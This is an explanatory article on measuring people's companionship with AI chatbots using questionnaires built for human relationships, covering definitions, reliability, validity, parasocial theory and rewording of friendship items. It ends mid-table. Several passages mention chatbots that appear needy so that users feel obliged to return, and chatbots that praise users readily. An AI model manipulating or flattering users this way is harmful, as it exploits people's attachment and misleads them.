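# Measuring companionship with AI chatbots using scales made for human relationships

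## How relationship researchers define and measure companionship

Companionship is sharing enjoyable time and activities for their own sake. Psychologists who study relationships treat it as one of several things that friends, partners and relatives give one another, alongside practical help, comfort and a feeling of safety. They usually measure it with a questionnaire in which a person rates a friend or partner on several statements, then combine the answers into a score.

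Researchers now ask people who regularly talk with chatbots many of the same questions used to study human relationships. The results are hard to compare. Banks and Li (2025), in *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Measurement of Machine Companionship*, reviewed 71 academic works on machine companionship and counted more than 50 different measured variables. When a work did not define companionship, Banks and Li instead recorded what its authors wrote about love, friendship or intimacy. Research on human relationships is older and has clearer definitions, although researchers in that field also disagree on some points.

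### Companionship and social support

The psychologist Karen Rook separated companionship from social support in a 1987 paper, *Social Support Versus Companionship*. Support is the aid and care that people give each other in times of need. Companionship is leisure and other activities that people share mainly for enjoyment. The same activity can be either one, depending on its purpose. For example, when two friends drive somewhere together, it is support if one is taking the other to a hospital appointment and companionship if they are going to the beach for the day.

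Most researchers at the time were interested in support, especially whether it protects people under stress. Cohen and Wills (1985), in *Stress, Social Support, and the Buffering Hypothesis*, compared two explanations of why people with more support tend to feel better. The main-effect model holds that support helps people whether or not they are under stress, while the buffering model holds that it helps mainly by protecting them when they are. A main effect appears in the data as a constant gap in distress between well-supported and poorly supported people, and a buffering effect appears as a gap that widens as stress rises. Cohen and Wills found evidence for both. Rook objected that a theory about coping with trouble leaves out much of ordinary social life, since people also see their friends when nothing is wrong.

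The early evidence came from surveys that questioned people only once. Stadler, Scholz and colleagues (2023) write in *How is companionship related to romantic partners' affect* that, in Rook's 1987 study and several similar ones, people who reported more companionship were more satisfied with their relationships and had fewer negative feelings. Such surveys can't establish the direction of the effect. A cheerful person may remember more good times and also rate every friend more highly.

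Stadler and colleagues used a stronger design, asking both members of each couple to fill in a short diary separately every evening for about a month. One study followed 57 couples in New York. The other two followed Swiss couples around the time of an attempt to stop smoking: 99 couples with one smoker and 83 in which both partners smoked. In all three studies, couples were in a better mood and more satisfied with the relationship on days when they reported more companionship than was usual for them. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for weekends, hours spent together and emotional support received that day. The adjustment for emotional support matters most for Rook's distinction, because it suggests that companionship is distinct from support.

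Companionship was not always associated with healthier behaviour. Smokers with a non-smoking partner smoked less on average if the couple reported more companionship, but when both partners smoked, they smoked more on days when they had more companionship than usual.

In a later overview, *Social Networks in Later Life*, Rook (2015) described the expected effects of support and companionship. Support should reduce distress and help people cope, but it can also leave them feeling indebted or less capable. Companionship should lift mood and self-worth and give some respite from problems that can't be fixed quickly. Rook noted that companionship is sometimes more strongly associated with psychological health than support is, and that researchers often fail to measure it, perhaps because it is so ordinary.

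*From exercise dose to social dose*, a review of group exercise programmes for lonely people, lists "companionship support" as one of four kinds of support, alongside emotional, practical and informational help. Banks and Li, by contrast, side with Rook and treat the meeting of needs, including the need for support, as a result of companionship rather than part of it. The choice matters for chatbot studies because, if a questionnaire mixes statements about having fun with statements about feeling comforted, a high total could come from someone who plays word games with a chatbot every evening or from someone who opens it only when upset.

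### What different relationships provide

The sociologist Robert Weiss proposed in 1974 that people need several things from their relationships and that one relationship rarely supplies them all. Weiss called these things provisions and listed six:

- attachment: closeness and a sense of safety, typically from a spouse or partner;
- social integration: belonging through shared interests and activities, typically from friends;
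- reassurance of worth: recognition of one's abilities, often from colleagues;
- reliable alliance: confidence that someone will help whatever happens, typically from family;
- guidance: advice from a person one trusts, such as a teacher or mentor;
- opportunity for nurturance: the experience of being needed, typically from caring for a child.

Companionship in Rook's sense is closest to social integration. The list also helps show which parts of a human relationship a chatbot might plausibly supply. Guidance is an easy case, but nurturance is harder because chatbots have no tangible needs for a user to attend to, as Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) point out in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*

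Weiss's provisions also help explain loneliness, which chatbot studies often measure. Perlman and Peplau (1998) define loneliness as the unpleasant experience of having a network of relationships that is significantly deficient in quantity or quality. It differs from social isolation, the objective condition of being alone or having few relationships. Researchers who follow Weiss distinguish emotional loneliness, the lack of a close attachment, from social loneliness, the lack of a circle of friends or neighbours. A person can therefore have plenty of companionship and still be lonely, for example after a spouse dies.

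If relationships specialize in this way, one should not easily replace another. Oleskiewicz (2020), in *Compensation for the Lack of Support and Companionship*, tested this with interviews from a nationally representative sample of 916 older adults. Those who lacked companionship from friends were lonelier, as Weiss's theory implies. But they were less lonely if they had companionship from other sources, whether or not they were married, so the specialization is not strict. Because the interviews came from a single wave, loneliness could also have affected how much company people had or remembered having.

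Oleskiewicz also distinguishes substitution, in which a new tie provides what a lost one used to, from compensation, in which well-being recovers as a result. Substitution can happen without compensation. In a 2004 study of widowed women aged 60 and over, Rook and a colleague found that many had made new friends or revived old friendships, but these ties were unrelated to the women's psychological health or, in some analyses, were associated with worse health. "We found little evidence of benefits," Rook told UCI News in *Shedding light on loneliness*. Someone may similarly get daily company from a chatbot without becoming less lonely, so a study has to measure both substitution and compensation.

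### The main families of questionnaires

A questionnaire consists of items, each a single question or statement. A scale is a set of items whose answers a researcher combines into one score. The target is the person or chatbot the respondent rates.

Researchers have published many relationship scales, most of which belong to a few families. A common choice for friendship quality is the Network of Relationships Inventory, which Wyndol Furman and Duane Buhrmester published in 1985 and based partly on Weiss's provisions. Susan Hendrick's Relationship Assessment Scale (1988) uses seven items to measure satisfaction. Arthur Aron and colleagues' Inclusion of Other in the Self scale (1992) measures closeness with a single picture item. Harry Reis and colleagues' Perceived Partner Responsiveness Scale measures the feeling that the other person understands, values and cares for you. Kelly Brennan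 and colleagues' Experiences in Close Relationships questionnaire (1998) measures attachment orientation, which is how anxious a person is about closeness and how much they avoid it.

| Family | Typical instrument | What respondents rate | Who answers | What researchers built it to describe or predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship quality | Network of Relationships Inventory | How much companionship, help, intimacy, conflict and so on a relationship contains | Originally children, about parents, siblings, friends and teachers | Differences between relationships; in later work, loneliness and adjustment |
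| Relationship satisfaction | Relationship Assessment Scale | How good the relationship is overall and how well it meets their needs | One or both partners in a couple | Whether the couple stays together |
| Closeness | Inclusion of Other in the Self scale | Which of seven pairs of overlapping circles best depicts the relationship | Either person in a relationship | Whether the relationship lasts |
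| Perceived responsiveness | Perceived Partner Responsiveness Scale | How far the other person understands, values and cares for them | Either person, about the other | Intimacy and well-being |
| Attachment | Experiences in Close Relationships | Their own worry about rejection and discomfort with closeness | Adults, usually about romantic partners in general | How people feel and act in close relationships, especially under strain |

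Of these five measures, only the Network of Relationships Inventory has a separate scale for companionship. The others measure things that often accompany it. Unlike the rest, the attachment questionnaire describes the respondent more than the person or chatbot they are answering about. A high anxiety score does not show that the respondent has an attachment bond, which is a tie to a particular figure whom they seek out for safety and miss when that figure is absent.

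### How a few answers become a measurement

One example is the companionship scale from the Network of Relationships Inventory. Furman and Buhrmester first gave the inventory to fifth- and sixth-grade children, who rated their friends as their greatest source of companionship. Stadler and colleagues later adapted two items for diaries kept by Swiss couples. Each partner rated whether they had enjoyed their time together that day and whether they had often laughed with each other, from 1 (definitely not true today) to 6 (completely true). A partner's score is the average of the two ratings.

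Companionship is a construct, a psychological quantity that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from answers or behaviour. A scale score, such as 4.5, is only evidence about it. Before relying on the score, a researcher needs to know how much of it is noise and whether the rest reflects companionship or something else.

**Reliability** concerns noise. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences and not from random error:

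reliability = real variance ÷ (real variance + error variance)

In the study of couples with one smoker, the two-item scale had a reliability of 0.96 for differences between couples over the whole month and 0.89 for changes from day to day. These are high values for two items, helped by the fact that many evenings of answers went into them. When people answer only once, researchers usually estimate reliability from how closely the items agree, most often with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For items with equal variances it depends on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

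alpha = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Two items that correlate at 0.6 give an alpha of 0.75, while ten items that all correlate at 0.6 with each other give 0.94. A high alpha may therefore mean only that the questionnaire is long or repetitive, and it does not prove that the items measure companionship.

Reliability falls when a researcher subtracts one score from another, because subtraction removes what the two scores have in common and keeps the error from both. Stadler and colleagues reported a reliability for day-to-day change of 0.89 for the couple's average, but 0.67 for the difference between the partners. If two scores have the same variance, the same reliability ρ and a correlation of *r*, the reliability of their difference is (ρ − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*). With a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6, the difference has a reliability of only 0.5. The same problem arises when researchers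 subtract people's ratings of a friend from their ratings of a chatbot.

**Factor analysis** identifies a small number of dimensions, called factors, from items whose answers rise and fall together. Two items are too few, because their one correlation is not enough to estimate two separate loadings (the strength of each item's link to the factor). The researcher would add items about, say, comfort and practical help, then check whether the items about fun form their own factor. If people's answers about friends separate in this way but their answers about a chatbot form a single factor, respondents may be reporting little more than a general liking for the chatbot. Researchers need further tests to establish measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the construct in the same way for friends and chatbots.

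**Convergent validity** means that a score agrees with other measures of the same construct. The partner's report is a good check. In the couples with one smoker, the two partners' companionship scores correlated at 0.56 across couples and 0.59 from day to day. A score should also be reasonably distinct from measures of other constructs, and the diary method looks weaker on this. Instead of the two Swiss items, the New York couples rated how "enjoyable" and "fun" the relationship had felt that day. In the same diary, they rated how "contented" and "satisfied" it had felt. Couples who were one point higher on companionship were 0.96 points higher on satisfaction, which implies a correlation close to 0.9. The couples may have been expressing one good opinion of the relationship rather than judging two things.

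**Predictive validity** is how well a score forecasts the outcomes it should. Aron and colleagues tested this for the overlapping circles by having people choose a pair and checking three months later whether the relationship still existed. Mood and companionship ratings from the same evening do not test predictive validity, since neither came first.

The wording of items can bias these checks. Rook observed that researchers tend to measure good exchanges as possibilities ("Who could you turn to...?") and bad ones as events ("Who let you down...?"). A chatbot is available at any hour, so it would score high on the first kind of question even if the person rarely used it. Questions about what happened in the past week avoid this problem.

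### Why human validation needs two people

Most of these checks depend on a second person. Researchers can ask both friends about the friendship, watch them together and follow up years later. Rook cites research in which close relatives and friends tended to confirm older adults' accounts of their social exchanges. Researchers have also observed spouses arguing in the laboratory and found that hostile behaviour is more reliably associated with cardiovascular reactions than supportive behaviour is. Other studies followed large samples for years and related people's social exchanges to later illness.

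Friendship is also defined by reciprocity, meaning that both friends give and receive. Hartup (1999), in *Friendships and adaptation across life span*, found that people emphasize reciprocity from the preschool years to old age, although what friends exchange changes greatly. Small children play together, adolescents socialize and confide, and older people value support and companionship. A friendship questionnaire for ten-year-olds therefore needs different items from one for retired people, even if both measure the same construct.

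A chatbot user has no human partner whose experience could confirm or contradict their own. How much this matters depends on the definition of companionship. Stadler and colleagues hold that it takes at least two people, and they expect partners to agree when it has occurred. On this definition, a user's report is at most half of the evidence, and a questionnaire that worked well for couples loses its most useful check, the partner's answers. Banks and Li accept that companionship can be one-sided. They define machine companionship as a coordinated connection that lasts over time, feels positive and is an end in itself, so a user's report can supply much of the evidence.

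Conversations with a chatbot leave a written record that researchers can analyze. Smith and colleagues describe a study in which participants had daily personal conversations with ChatGPT for four weeks, and a language model then sorted the conversations by topic. The most common topics were emotional support and empathy, small talk, and advice. The first and third are closer to support than to companionship. Transcripts cannot show whether participants enjoyed the conversations, so researchers still have to ask them.

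### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots

People look for company from two kinds of chatbot. Companion apps, such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi.AI, are designed for an ongoing personal relationship. Replika's website calls it "the AI companion who cares". General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are assistants for writing, coding and answering questions, but some people also use them for company. Smith and colleagues include both in their analysis because they are interested in the effects on people who want companionship, whichever kind of chatbot they use.

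The difference between Replika and ChatGPT matters considerably for measurement. Someone who downloads Replika has usually chosen to start, or at least try, some kind of relationship, and will not be surprised by a question about it. Someone who uses ChatGPT for work and occasionally chats with it may find the same question odd, or may answer by rating how useful it is. The samples also differ. In one survey of 145 Replika users cited by Smith and colleagues, 88% called the chatbot their "partner". Smith and colleagues note that most studies in the field have used small convenience samples or volunteers who were already users. A figure like 88% therefore describes committed users, not the public.

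Figures for the wider population depend on whether a survey asks about using chatbots for companionship or about feeling attached to them. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* reported in 2026 on a survey in the United States and Britain by Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. Nearly 80% of respondents aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using AI chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond or attachment to an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

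Axios gives no separate figures for companion apps and general-purpose chatbots. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini say that people rarely use these chatbots as companions. This may not conflict with the survey, because a large share of users could each have a few such conversations among hundreds about other things. Counts of registered users are no more useful, because they don't show how often people talk to a chatbot or why. Smith and colleagues give one such count, 660 million, for XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that Microsoft developed.

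## Stating what has to carry over from people to chatbots

A researcher who gives a friendship questionnaire to chatbot users assumes that something about friendship carries over from people to chatbots. That assumption can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that users' feelings about a chatbot have the same structure as feelings about a friend, that the relationship has the same properties on both sides, or that it has the same consequences.

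| Claim | What it means for companionship | Evidence it needs | How a failure shows in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Enjoyment, comfort and closeness are as distinct from each other for a chatbot as for a friend, and are related in the same way | Comparable answers about both targets, factor analysis, and experiments that change one feeling and check the others | Items that form separate factors for friends merge into one factor for chatbots |
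| Relationship | Both parties give, receive and change | Transcripts, memory tests and knowledge of how the product works, as well as users' answers | Users report mutual influence, but the chatbot's replies do not depend on their shared history |
| Consequences | Company from a chatbot leads to the same outcomes as company from a friend | Follow-up over time with a comparison group | Scores for friends forecast later mood or loneliness, and scores for chatbots do not |

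High scores alone do not support the experience claim, since they may reflect only a general liking for the chatbot. Answers to the different questions also have to correlate as they do when people rate friends, and the same causes have to raise or lower them.

One experiment described by Smith and colleagues supports the experience claim but not the relationship claim. Among people, closeness tends to grow when one person reveals something personal and the other's response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. In the three-week experiment, researchers had a chatbot reveal nothing, a little or a lot about itself. When the chatbot revealed more, participants also revealed more and reported greater intimacy, much as they would with a person. But the chatbot had no memories or fears to reveal, so only the participants were actually confiding anything.

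A consequence of human relationships can also carry over to chatbots when the relationship is not the same on both sides. After the companion app Soulmate closed, former users described the loss as akin to a death. Their grief does not show that the app was ever attached to them, or that other consequences carry over, such as the benefits people get from supporting a friend.

### Whether a chatbot can be a partner in a close relationship

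To test the relationship claim, researchers need a list of properties to look for. Smith and colleagues take theirs from *Close Relationships*, a 1983 book by the psychologist Harold Kelley and colleagues. In Kelley's account, two people have a relationship if they are interdependent, meaning that each one's actions affect the other. The relationship is close if this influence is strong, diverse, frequent and long-lasting.

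Chatbots easily meet the minimum, because a user's messages change the chatbot's replies, and the replies can leave the user pleased or upset. The four criteria for closeness are harder to meet.

Smith and colleagues judge the strength of influence to be uneven between user and chatbot. Some Replika users say they changed their habits on the chatbot's advice, while a user can change what the chatbot writes but not the language model that generates it. Smith and colleagues also mention that OpenAI uses data from users to fine-tune ChatGPT, so users as a group may affect later versions, but this is different from one partner influencing another. The criterion is also difficult to apply to the chatbot's side because it is unclear what would count as a good or bad outcome for a chatbot.

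When researchers asked 66 Replika users what they talked about with the chatbot, almost all listed several topics, ranging from science and current events to mental health and sex. Smith and colleagues argue that this variety is still limited to conversation. People in close relationships also eat together, raise children and do chores.

Frequency is the easiest criterion to meet. The 19 Replika users in one survey spent an average of two to three hours a day with the chatbot. But frequency partly reflects commercial design. Microsoft judges XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns per session, and the average rose from 5 in the first generation to 23 in the sixth. Frequency also depends on who takes part. In a two-week study of new Replika users, the average conversation length fell from 20 minutes on the first day to about 10 minutes from the third day onward. Researchers who treat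 frequency as a sign of closeness should therefore record how people came to use the chatbot and whether a subscription limits their access.

Smith and colleagues accept that people can stay in contact with a chatbot over a long period. In a survey of 92 users of companion chatbots, the average relationship had lasted about six months, and some Replika users report relationships of several years. But Smith and colleagues argue that time alone is not enough for a close relationship, because close human relationships build on a shared past. Replika users complained on Reddit that they had to keep reminding the chatbot of their names and interests.

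### Memory and shared activity in late 2026

Poor memory is no longer a safe general reason to say that chatbots fail the duration criterion. Smith and colleagues themselves expected technology to overcome this limitation, and Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026), in *AI-RP*, list adaptive memory among the features of modern chatbots. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who use companion chatbots, reports that continuity between conversations gives the relationship a shared past.

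The same study treats continuity as the user's sense that earlier conversations remain available, which is evidence about the user's experience. A researcher can test whether the chatbot actually draws on past conversations by mentioning a detail in the first week and checking whether later replies use it correctly without a reminder. The researcher should also report the product version, the subscription type and whether memory was switched on, because the result may not apply to other set-ups. Even perfect recall would not make the influence mutual in Kelley's sense, because stored facts about a user can change the replies without changing anything else about the chatbot.

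The point about conversation has held up better, although "talk-only" needs a careful definition. Rupprechter and colleagues still describe chatbots as entities that people meet only through a display. But chatbots can also search the internet and complete tasks, as Smith and colleagues note, so they do more than talk. They still have no body, so they cannot share a meal or a walk with someone.

A chatbot's lack of a body matters less for companionship than for practical help. Word games and invented stories are leisure activities that a user can enjoy for their own sake, even in text. An item such as "We go out together" would give a chatbot a low score because it assumes that both parties have bodies, whereas an item about having fun together does not. A researcher should therefore decide whether physical activity is part of the construct or just a common way for human friends to spend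 time.

### What a close relationship does for people

A relationship with a chatbot could meet the definition of a close relationship without providing what people get from one. Smith and colleagues therefore examine three functions separately: feelings of connection, social support and personal growth.

They conclude that chatbots can make people feel understood and cared for, but cannot offer the reward of being chosen by someone who was free not to choose them. Chatbots can comfort and advise, but they can't pick up a relative from the airport, and users have few chances to support them in return. They can also let people explore an interest or identity without being judged, though the novelty tends to fade, partly because a chatbot that adapts to its user offers few surprises.

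Smith and colleagues argue that the largest gap between chatbot and human relationships is mutuality. Because a chatbot makes only superficial requests, its user misses the benefits of negotiating, compromising and making sacrifices for a partner. They expect better memory and physical robots to remove some of the other limits. They are more doubtful that a machine could replace care from a person with limited time and energy, though they accept that the psychological difference between human and chatbot empathy is an empirical question.

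Findings about companion chatbots also depend on who took part. Studies of existing users, who chose the product and stayed with it, have generally reached positive conclusions. People whom researchers assigned to use one may never have wanted it, and they have generally lost interest quickly. Neither kind of study can establish what would happen if companion chatbots became common in the general population.

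Smith and colleagues do not treat shared enjoyment as a separate function. Connection, support and growth can all accompany companionship, but none of them is companionship in Rook's sense. A study of people who chat with a bot for fun therefore can't simply adopt the conclusions of Smith and colleagues. It needs a definition of companionship that could apply to a machine.

### How Banks and Li define machine companionship

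Banks and Li reviewed the literature to look for a definition of companionship. Their search in October 2024 returned 5,708 records, which they screened down to 71 works published from 2017 onward. The works had to be mainly about social relationships with machines, and empirical studies had to involve repeated interaction. Only 31 of the 71 explicitly defined companionship or a related idea such as friendship, and four defined companionship by name.

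Measurement was equally inconsistent. The 24 studies that used quantitative self-reports most often measured intimacy (seven studies) and attachment (five). To measure attachment, some researchers asked whether users felt attached to the machine, others adapted questions about attachment to brands, and others measured the respondent's general attachment style. Banks and Li counted 28 measures adapted from research on human relationships, often not validated for machines, and 20 designed for machines. Robots and voice assistants were more common in the review than text chatbots, so a measure that worked in one of these studies may not suit ChatGPT or Replika.

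From this literature Banks and Li derived a definition of machine companionship with five parts:

- **Autotelic** means that the connection is valuable in itself. Banks and Li include company that arises through other activities people do for their own sake, such as games and fantasy.
- **Coordinated** means that the human and machine communicate, do something together or are simply present together. This is broader than the shared activity with which Banks and Li began.
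- **A connection between human and machine** can be more or less symmetrical. The human takes part voluntarily, but the machine may not.
- **Unfolds over time** covers how long the connection lasts, how often the two interact, and whether it stays the same or develops.
- **Subjectively positive** means that the person has favourable feelings about the machine, themselves, what happens between them or the future they imagine.

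The word "autotelic" causes the most difficulty in practice. Banks and Li considered allowing practical motives as well, but decided that this would confuse using a machine with valuing a relationship with it. Yet they found that the dominant form of coordination in the literature was a request followed by a response. General-purpose chatbots make the problem worse, because someone may ask for help with a spreadsheet and stay to joke about it. Classifying people as "companionship users" will miss this mix of motives. A better approach is to ask about the purpose of particular conversations and allow more than one answer.

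This definition mostly concerns the user's experience and the observable interaction. It does not require a machine to care about anyone, and Banks and Li deliberately excluded the authenticity of the relationship. Banks has since developed a companionship scale.

The definition is still broader than Rook's, because the positive experiences that Banks and Li collected from the literature include comfort, relief and a feeling of safety as well as fun. A researcher who uses this definition to study companionship as shared enjoyment should therefore score enjoyment and comfort separately.

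### What a positive definition leaves out

Human companions can be annoying, and friendship questionnaires often measure conflict as well as enjoyment. Defining machine companionship as a positive connection would exclude some relationships that researchers may want to study. Rupprechter and colleagues mention users who bully or troll their chatbots. Smith and colleagues describe chatbots that appear needy, which can make users feel obliged to return. These users may have a lasting connection with the chatbot even if they don't enjoy it.

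Mixed experiences are harder to classify. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on Character.AI, reports that some users missed real-life engagements to spend more time on the site. Someone could enjoy every conversation and still regret the overall effect. Relationships can also change suddenly. When the company behind Replika temporarily removed erotic role-play in 2023, users' negative posts increased for nearly a month. Under a strict reading of the definition, a user who felt only distress after the change no longer had machine companionship, even though the relationship was affecting them most at that point.

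Selecting only positive relationships can also weaken the associations a study is looking for. Suppose that enjoyment correlates with later well-being at *r* among all regular users, and that a researcher then selects people by their enjoyment scores. If *u* is the standard deviation of enjoyment in the selected group divided by the standard deviation among all regular users, the expected correlation under the usual linear assumptions is:

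selected correlation = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the correlation is 0.5 among all users and the sample has half their spread in enjoyment, the correlation in the sample falls to about 0.28. The researcher may then conclude that enjoyment matters little, even though the correlation fell because nearly everyone in the sample enjoyed the chatbot.

Dropping people from a follow-up study when they stop enjoying the chatbot can raise average satisfaction even if nobody becomes more satisfied. A safer approach is to recruit people by how often and why they talk to the chatbot, keep them in the study even if their experience turns bad, and measure positive and negative experiences separately. Researchers can still treat enjoyment as necessary for companionship when they analyze the data, but they should not use it to decide who enters the study.

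### Whether the relationship is parasocial

Many researchers avoid the question of what a chatbot contributes by calling the bond parasocial. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial interaction in 1956 to describe how television audiences responded to performers. In this "seeming face-to-face relationship", as they called it (quoted in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, 2026), the viewer feels a personal connection to a performer who does not know them. Later researchers distinguished parasocial interaction, which happens while someone is watching, from a parasocial relationship, which lasts between programmes.

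Both terms imply that something is one-sided, but definitions differ on what. Schramm, in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*, says it is the communication, because the performer's actions reach the viewer but the viewer's reactions do not reach the performer. EBSCO instead describes a relationship in which one person knows a great deal about the other. *Construct validation and measurement invariance of the Parasocial Relationships in Social Media* emphasizes that the performer cannot reciprocate. All three are usually true of a television presenter, but with a chatbot one can be true while another is false.

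If one-sidedness concerns communication, interaction with a chatbot is not parasocial, because the chatbot replies to what the user writes and the user can respond. Rupprechter and colleagues call this the "interactivity problem" and argue that theories of online conversation between people would be a better starting point. Banks and Li also object that the parasocial label ignores the messages that pass in both directions. Liu (2025) reviewed the research in *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?* and found that it tends to misinterpret parasocial interaction when applying the concept to AI. Liu recommends keeping the concept within its intended boundaries.

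But replying is different from knowing or caring. Rupprechter and colleagues accept much of this, even though they reject the parasocial model of interaction. They write that chatbots lack lived experience and emotional intent, but that users still infer care and intimacy, which creates an "illusion of mutuality". *Caught in a Mafia Romance* suggests that personal replies could make this illusion more powerful than a bond with a celebrity. The replies would then strengthen the one-sided bond without making it mutual.

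Knowing someone and caring about them also need to be treated separately. A fan may know the life story of a celebrity who has never heard of them. A chatbot with memory reverses this imbalance, because it can store facts about the user's job, family and worries but has no comparable life story for the user to learn. Whether storing these facts counts as knowing the user is debatable, but the chatbot certainly has more information about the user than a television presenter has about a viewer. The strongest remaining reason to call the relationship parasocial is that the chatbot doesn't care about the user.

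Researchers still use the term "parasocial". *Loneliness to consumption intention* applies parasocial theory to AI companion apps, while accepting that the apps' personalized replies may strengthen users' sense that the relationship is reciprocal. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* cites Liu's warning but still places its work in the parasocial tradition. Using the term is reasonable if researchers state which kind of one-sidedness they mean. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a high "parasocial" score means that users felt the chatbot was responding to them, believed that it cared, or only liked it.

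The confusion can affect results. Rupprechter and colleagues criticize a scale that includes both an item about an exchange ("Interactions with my Replika are reciprocal and mutual") and one about an established bond ("My Replika is like a friend"). When researchers used the scale to predict attachment, they got a standardized coefficient of 0.74, partly because the predictor already contained some of the outcome. Rupprechter and colleagues report that measures based on behaviour gave associations of about 0.20. The contrast supports their criticism, but overlapping items may not explain the whole difference. Two questionnaires answered by the same person also tend to correlate because that person's mood and answering habits affect both.

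### Whether a machine can be a friend

Philosophers have asked whether a machine can care about someone. They often start from Aristotle's idea of virtue friendship, a lasting relationship of mutual goodwill between good people who value each other for their own sake. On this view, usefulness and pleasant conversation are not enough for the highest form of friendship.

Banks and Li summarize two objections to machine friendship. The sociologist Margaret Archer argued in 2021 that machines cannot be authentic friends because they lack subjectivity, cannot reflect on themselves and have no interests of their own. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objected on ethical grounds in 2010. She argued that machines should remain clearly subordinate to people, because treating them otherwise could distort human values or dehumanize their users. Her objection could hold even if a machine behaved exactly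 like a friend.

In a 2019 paper defending robot friendship, the philosopher John Danaher argued that the shortcomings of present machines are technical and could disappear with time. He also argued that people judge a human friend's goodwill from behavior, since they cannot inspect the friend's inner life, and that a machine that consistently behaved the same way would give them similar grounds for calling it a friend. Critics can reply that people have another reason to infer goodwill from a human's behavior, because they know from their own lives that humans have feelings.

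The disagreement affects which evidence could support the relationship claim. If consistent behaviour is enough, researchers can look for it in transcripts and long-term tests. If friendship also requires an inner life, they would need independent evidence that the chatbot has one, since its replies and its users' answers would not be enough.

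## Rewording questionnaires about friends and writing new ones

Researchers can measure companionship with a chatbot by replacing "my friend" with "my chatbot" in a questionnaire about friends, or by writing new items. Rewording is quicker and lets them compare chatbot scores with decades of results about friends. New items can describe what people do with chatbots, but nobody knows how a typical friend would score on them.

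The best questionnaires to reword are those that already cover several kinds of relationship. In *Children's Perceptions of the Personal Relationships in Their Social Networks*, Furman and Buhrmester (1985) asked 199 children the same 30 questions about their parents, grandparents, siblings, friends and teachers. Three questions measured each of ten qualities. Because the wording stayed the same, the researchers could compare the relationships directly.

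Even so, the questions worked less well for some of the people the children rated. Of the 90 scale scores in the study, 88 had an alpha above 0.60, but companionship with teachers had 0.47 and conflict with grandparents had 0.57. The companionship answers probably correlated poorly for teachers because children can enjoy a teacher's company in class without ever spending free time with them. The same problem could arise with a chatbot, which differs from a friend much more than a teacher does.

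Translation alone can sometimes change a scale's structure. Kasik et al. (2024), in *Friendship functions in adolescence*, could not confirm the original structure of the McGill Friendship Questionnaire in Hungary and kept 26 of its 30 items. Researchers who reword a scale for chatbots therefore have to validate it again, and lose much of the time they saved by not writing a new one. They can also combine reworded and new items, using a short core that means the same for friends and chatbots and a separate set about chatbots alone.

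### Friendship items, one dimension at a time

The Network of Relationships Inventory and the McGill questionnaire measure many of the same things. One of the inventory's several versions, which Furman and Buhrmester (2009) call the Social Provisions Version, covers conflict and seven social needs, including companionship, help and intimacy. PhenX Toolkit's *Qualities of Personal Relationships* gives the full wording and scoring of another, the Behavioral Systems Version. Respondents to the McGill questionnaire rate 30 statements, which have a blank for a close friend's name, from 0 (never) to 8 (always).

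Companionship items can be reworded for chatbots fairly well, with exceptions. The Behavioral Systems Version has three such items. A chatbot user can easily judge how much they and the chatbot "play around and have fun". The item about spending free time together changes meaning, because a person can leave a chatbot open all evening while watching television. The third item, about how often the two "go places and do enjoyable things together", combines doing enjoyable things, which a chatbot can do, with going places, which it can't.

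One unsuitable item can distort the score. Suppose a user gives both a friend and a chatbot 4 out of 5 for fun and for free time, but gives the friend 4 and the chatbot 1 on a third item that requires a body. The friend's average is 4 and the chatbot's is 3, entirely because of the third item. Under the scoring rules in PhenX Toolkit, a researcher can average two items when the third is missing, so a "does not apply" option would work. The researcher then has to leave the same item out of the friend's score so that both averages cover the same questions.

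Items about help are still easy to answer, but their meaning changes. *Exploring friendship quality and the practice of savoring* gives "___ helps me when I need it" as a sample McGill item. A high rating for a friend partly reflects loyalty, because a friend who helps gives up time and could have refused. A chatbot helps whoever is logged in, so the same rating mostly reflects how well the product works. Another McGill item, about receiving compliments for doing something well, is almost trivially true of the many chatbots that praise their users readily.

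*Developmental changes in best friendship quality during emerging adulthood* includes an intimacy item, "How often do you share secrets and private feelings with this person?" The item makes sense for a chatbot, and some users tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. But someone who pastes in a medical report for the chatbot to explain has also shared private information, possibly without feeling any closer to the chatbot. The item also covers only what the respondent shares, so a high score does not show that confiding is mutual.

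Reliable alliance is harder to adapt to chatbots. *Social Provisions in Adolescents' Relationships With Parents, Best Friends, and Teachers* (Ribeiro, Veríssimo and colleagues, 2026) uses the item "How sure are you that this relationship will last no matter what?" For a friendship, "no matter what" suggests quarrels and hard times. Chatbot users may reasonably base their answers on things other than loyalty. One may choose the highest rating because a program can't walk out, while another may choose the lowest because the company could close the service, as happened with Soulmate.

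The conflict items are written for two parties who can quarrel. A user can get annoyed with a chatbot, but the two will rarely argue if the chatbot is designed to be agreeable, so most ratings will be near the bottom of the scale. Users may still have serious complaints that a conflict score would not capture, for example that the chatbot forgets things, refuses requests or changed its personality after an update.

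*Perceived Support* describes the Social Provisions Scale, which measures nurturance with items such as "There are people who depend on me for help". Chatbots don't need help, so a version reworded to be about a chatbot would be false if read literally. But some chatbots appear needy, as Smith and colleagues note, and a user who has just read that the chatbot missed them might agree with the item. Another user who saw the same message might disagree because they know the chatbot is a program. The ratings would then reflect how literally people read the item.

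The table lists ways these problems could appear in the data and gives example replacement items, which would also need testing.

| Dimension | Sign that the old item has failed | Possible item for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship | Only the item about going places gives the chatbot a low score | "I had fun with [Name] this week" |
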